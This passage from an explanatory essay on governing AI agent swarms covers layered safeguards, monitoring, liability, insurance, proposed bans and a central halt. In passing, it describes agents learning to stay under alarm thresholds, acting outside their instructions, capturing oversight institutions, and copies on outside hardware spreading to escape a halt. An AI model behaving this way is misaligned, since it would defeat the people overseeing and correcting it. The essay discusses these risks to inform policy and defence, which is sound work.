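The second layer would require each agent to resist manipulation, operate in its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because it may have given work to others that are still running, so the system has to keep track of every helper. Schlosser (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*, reports that Cantwell complained in September 2026 that the US Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing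 of frontier models. This layer needs such testing, but tests can miss problems, since the American and Indian driving models would each have passed a test on their own roads.

Monitoring the whole system is meant to catch what individual tests miss. Software would watch for signs such as sudden jumps in a group's abilities or a cluster of agents gathering unusual amounts of computing power. A fixed alarm threshold would soon become useless, because agents could learn to stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden thresholds that change, like the checks in a financial audit, but then honest users couldn't be sure what would trigger a pause. Full monitoring would also give someone a record of nearly everything agents do for their users, which would be a serious loss of privacy.

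The regulatory layer includes liability, insurance, limits on how much power one group of agents can gather, and agreements between countries so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. Calls for rules increased in the autumn of 2026. Wright (2026), in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, links these calls to agents that work together better and more often act outside their instructions. Such regulation needs central institutions, such as a registry and an authority that can pause the market. A powerful company, a government or the agents themselves could gain control of those institutions and use the safeguards as weapons.

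Four layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the failures are independent, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if the software that monitors the market and the AI judges that certify the agents' work run on the same model as the agents, one flaw could disable several layers together. The chance of missing an event could then be close to one in ten. Regulators should therefore pay as much attention to which models the safeguards run on as to how many safeguards there are.

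Many of these measures don't exist yet. The plan also assumes that most agents would join a market with rules, so it would do little about a criminal who runs agents outside that market.

### Who answers for an agent?

To make liability possible, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identifier linked to its legal owner. An agent would also have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

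Unlike banning a dishonest human trader, banning one copy of an AI system achieves almost nothing, because its owner can start another with the same weights within seconds. Penalties therefore have to reach the owner, and sometimes the developer. A registry of agents would be incomplete, because people who plan to commit crimes won't register theirs, and nobody can force an open-weight model on a private computer to identify itself. But it would still make some frauds harder if banks and online services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

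Liability is simplest when one company runs the whole team of agents. Corporate law holds a firm responsible as a single entity, without working out which employee caused each part of the harm, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating groups of agents in a similar way. Liability is much harder to assign when 50 companies each own one agent and every agent did its own part correctly. A court could make every owner pay a share, but owners would then pay for mistakes they could not have prevented.

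Insurance could give owners a reason to be careful, because an insurer can charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the worst. But such insurance is difficult to offer when copies share the same flaws. Insurers can pay for house fires because few houses burn down on the same day, whereas a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from every customer at once, as an earthquake does. Governments might have to cover the largest losses, and if they charged owners little for that coverage, they would weaken the incentive to be careful.

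### Should large teams of agents be illegal?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants a simpler rule: "large swarms of agents should be outlawed." Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, argues that agents need a human who follows what they are doing, and that a person can do this only for a small group, perhaps fewer than ten.

One person reading 5 tokens a second would need about 3,600 years of full-time work to read everything the agents wrote in the Navier–Stokes project. The agents sent each other about 30,000 messages an hour. About 85 people could have kept up with those messages by reading each in ten seconds, but they would have understood few of them without seeing the surrounding work.

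The same project is a good argument against a ban. People didn't have to read the agents' work to trust the proof, because a computer had checked every step. Where such a check exists, supervisors can judge the result and limit what the agents can access while they work. Ten agents with access to a hospital's systems could do more harm than 10,000 that can only write mathematics and run code in a closed environment.

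A limit on numbers would also be hard to define. An ordinary coding session can launch a dozen helpers for a few minutes, so a limit of ten would make common products illegal. A company could get around that limit by splitting 10,000 agents into 1,000 groups of ten that share a folder. Regulators could instead limit the computing power that one project uses, which is easier to measure, but this would restrict harmless and dangerous projects alike. Criminals with open-weight models would ignore either rule.

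Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would limit autonomy instead. They argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent, so developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents. This seems to address the danger more directly than limiting the number of agents, since a large team that must ask before every purchase or deletion can do limited harm. But Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act without human involvement to have a competitive advantage over those that wait for people, so companies would be under pressure to turn approval into a formality.

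### A fast central halt

A company that can't follow what its agents are doing can at least prepare to stop them. Suppose a central system can stop all of a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the average speed of the Navier–Stokes agents, each agent would write about 1,400 more tokens in that time, and a team of 10,000 would write about 14 million. Each agent could still finish a harmful command it had already begun, but it probably couldn't complete a long new plan.

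The time before the order matters far more. If people need six hours to notice that something is wrong, the 35 seconds are less than 1% of the delay. Automatic triggers would be faster, but they would also raise false alarms, and a company that lost a day's work to each one would soon be tempted to make the triggers less sensitive. Tomašev and colleagues propose milder steps before a full stop, such as slowing suspicious agents, and a safe way to resume after a false alarm.

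Halting the copies also becomes more harmful as people come to depend on them. If hospitals, power companies and banks all ran on one model, stopping it entirely might do more immediate harm than the fault, and whoever had the authority to stop it might hesitate too long. When the fault is in one project, stopping only that project's jobs reduces this problem. But a fault in the weights is present in every job, so customers need a different model ready to take over.

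A company can halt copies only while it controls the machines they run on. It can't stop copies that run on someone else's hardware, whether from stolen weights or an open-weight model. Authorities would have to find those machines and disconnect them one by one, and the machines' owners or the copies themselves could start more copies in the meantime.
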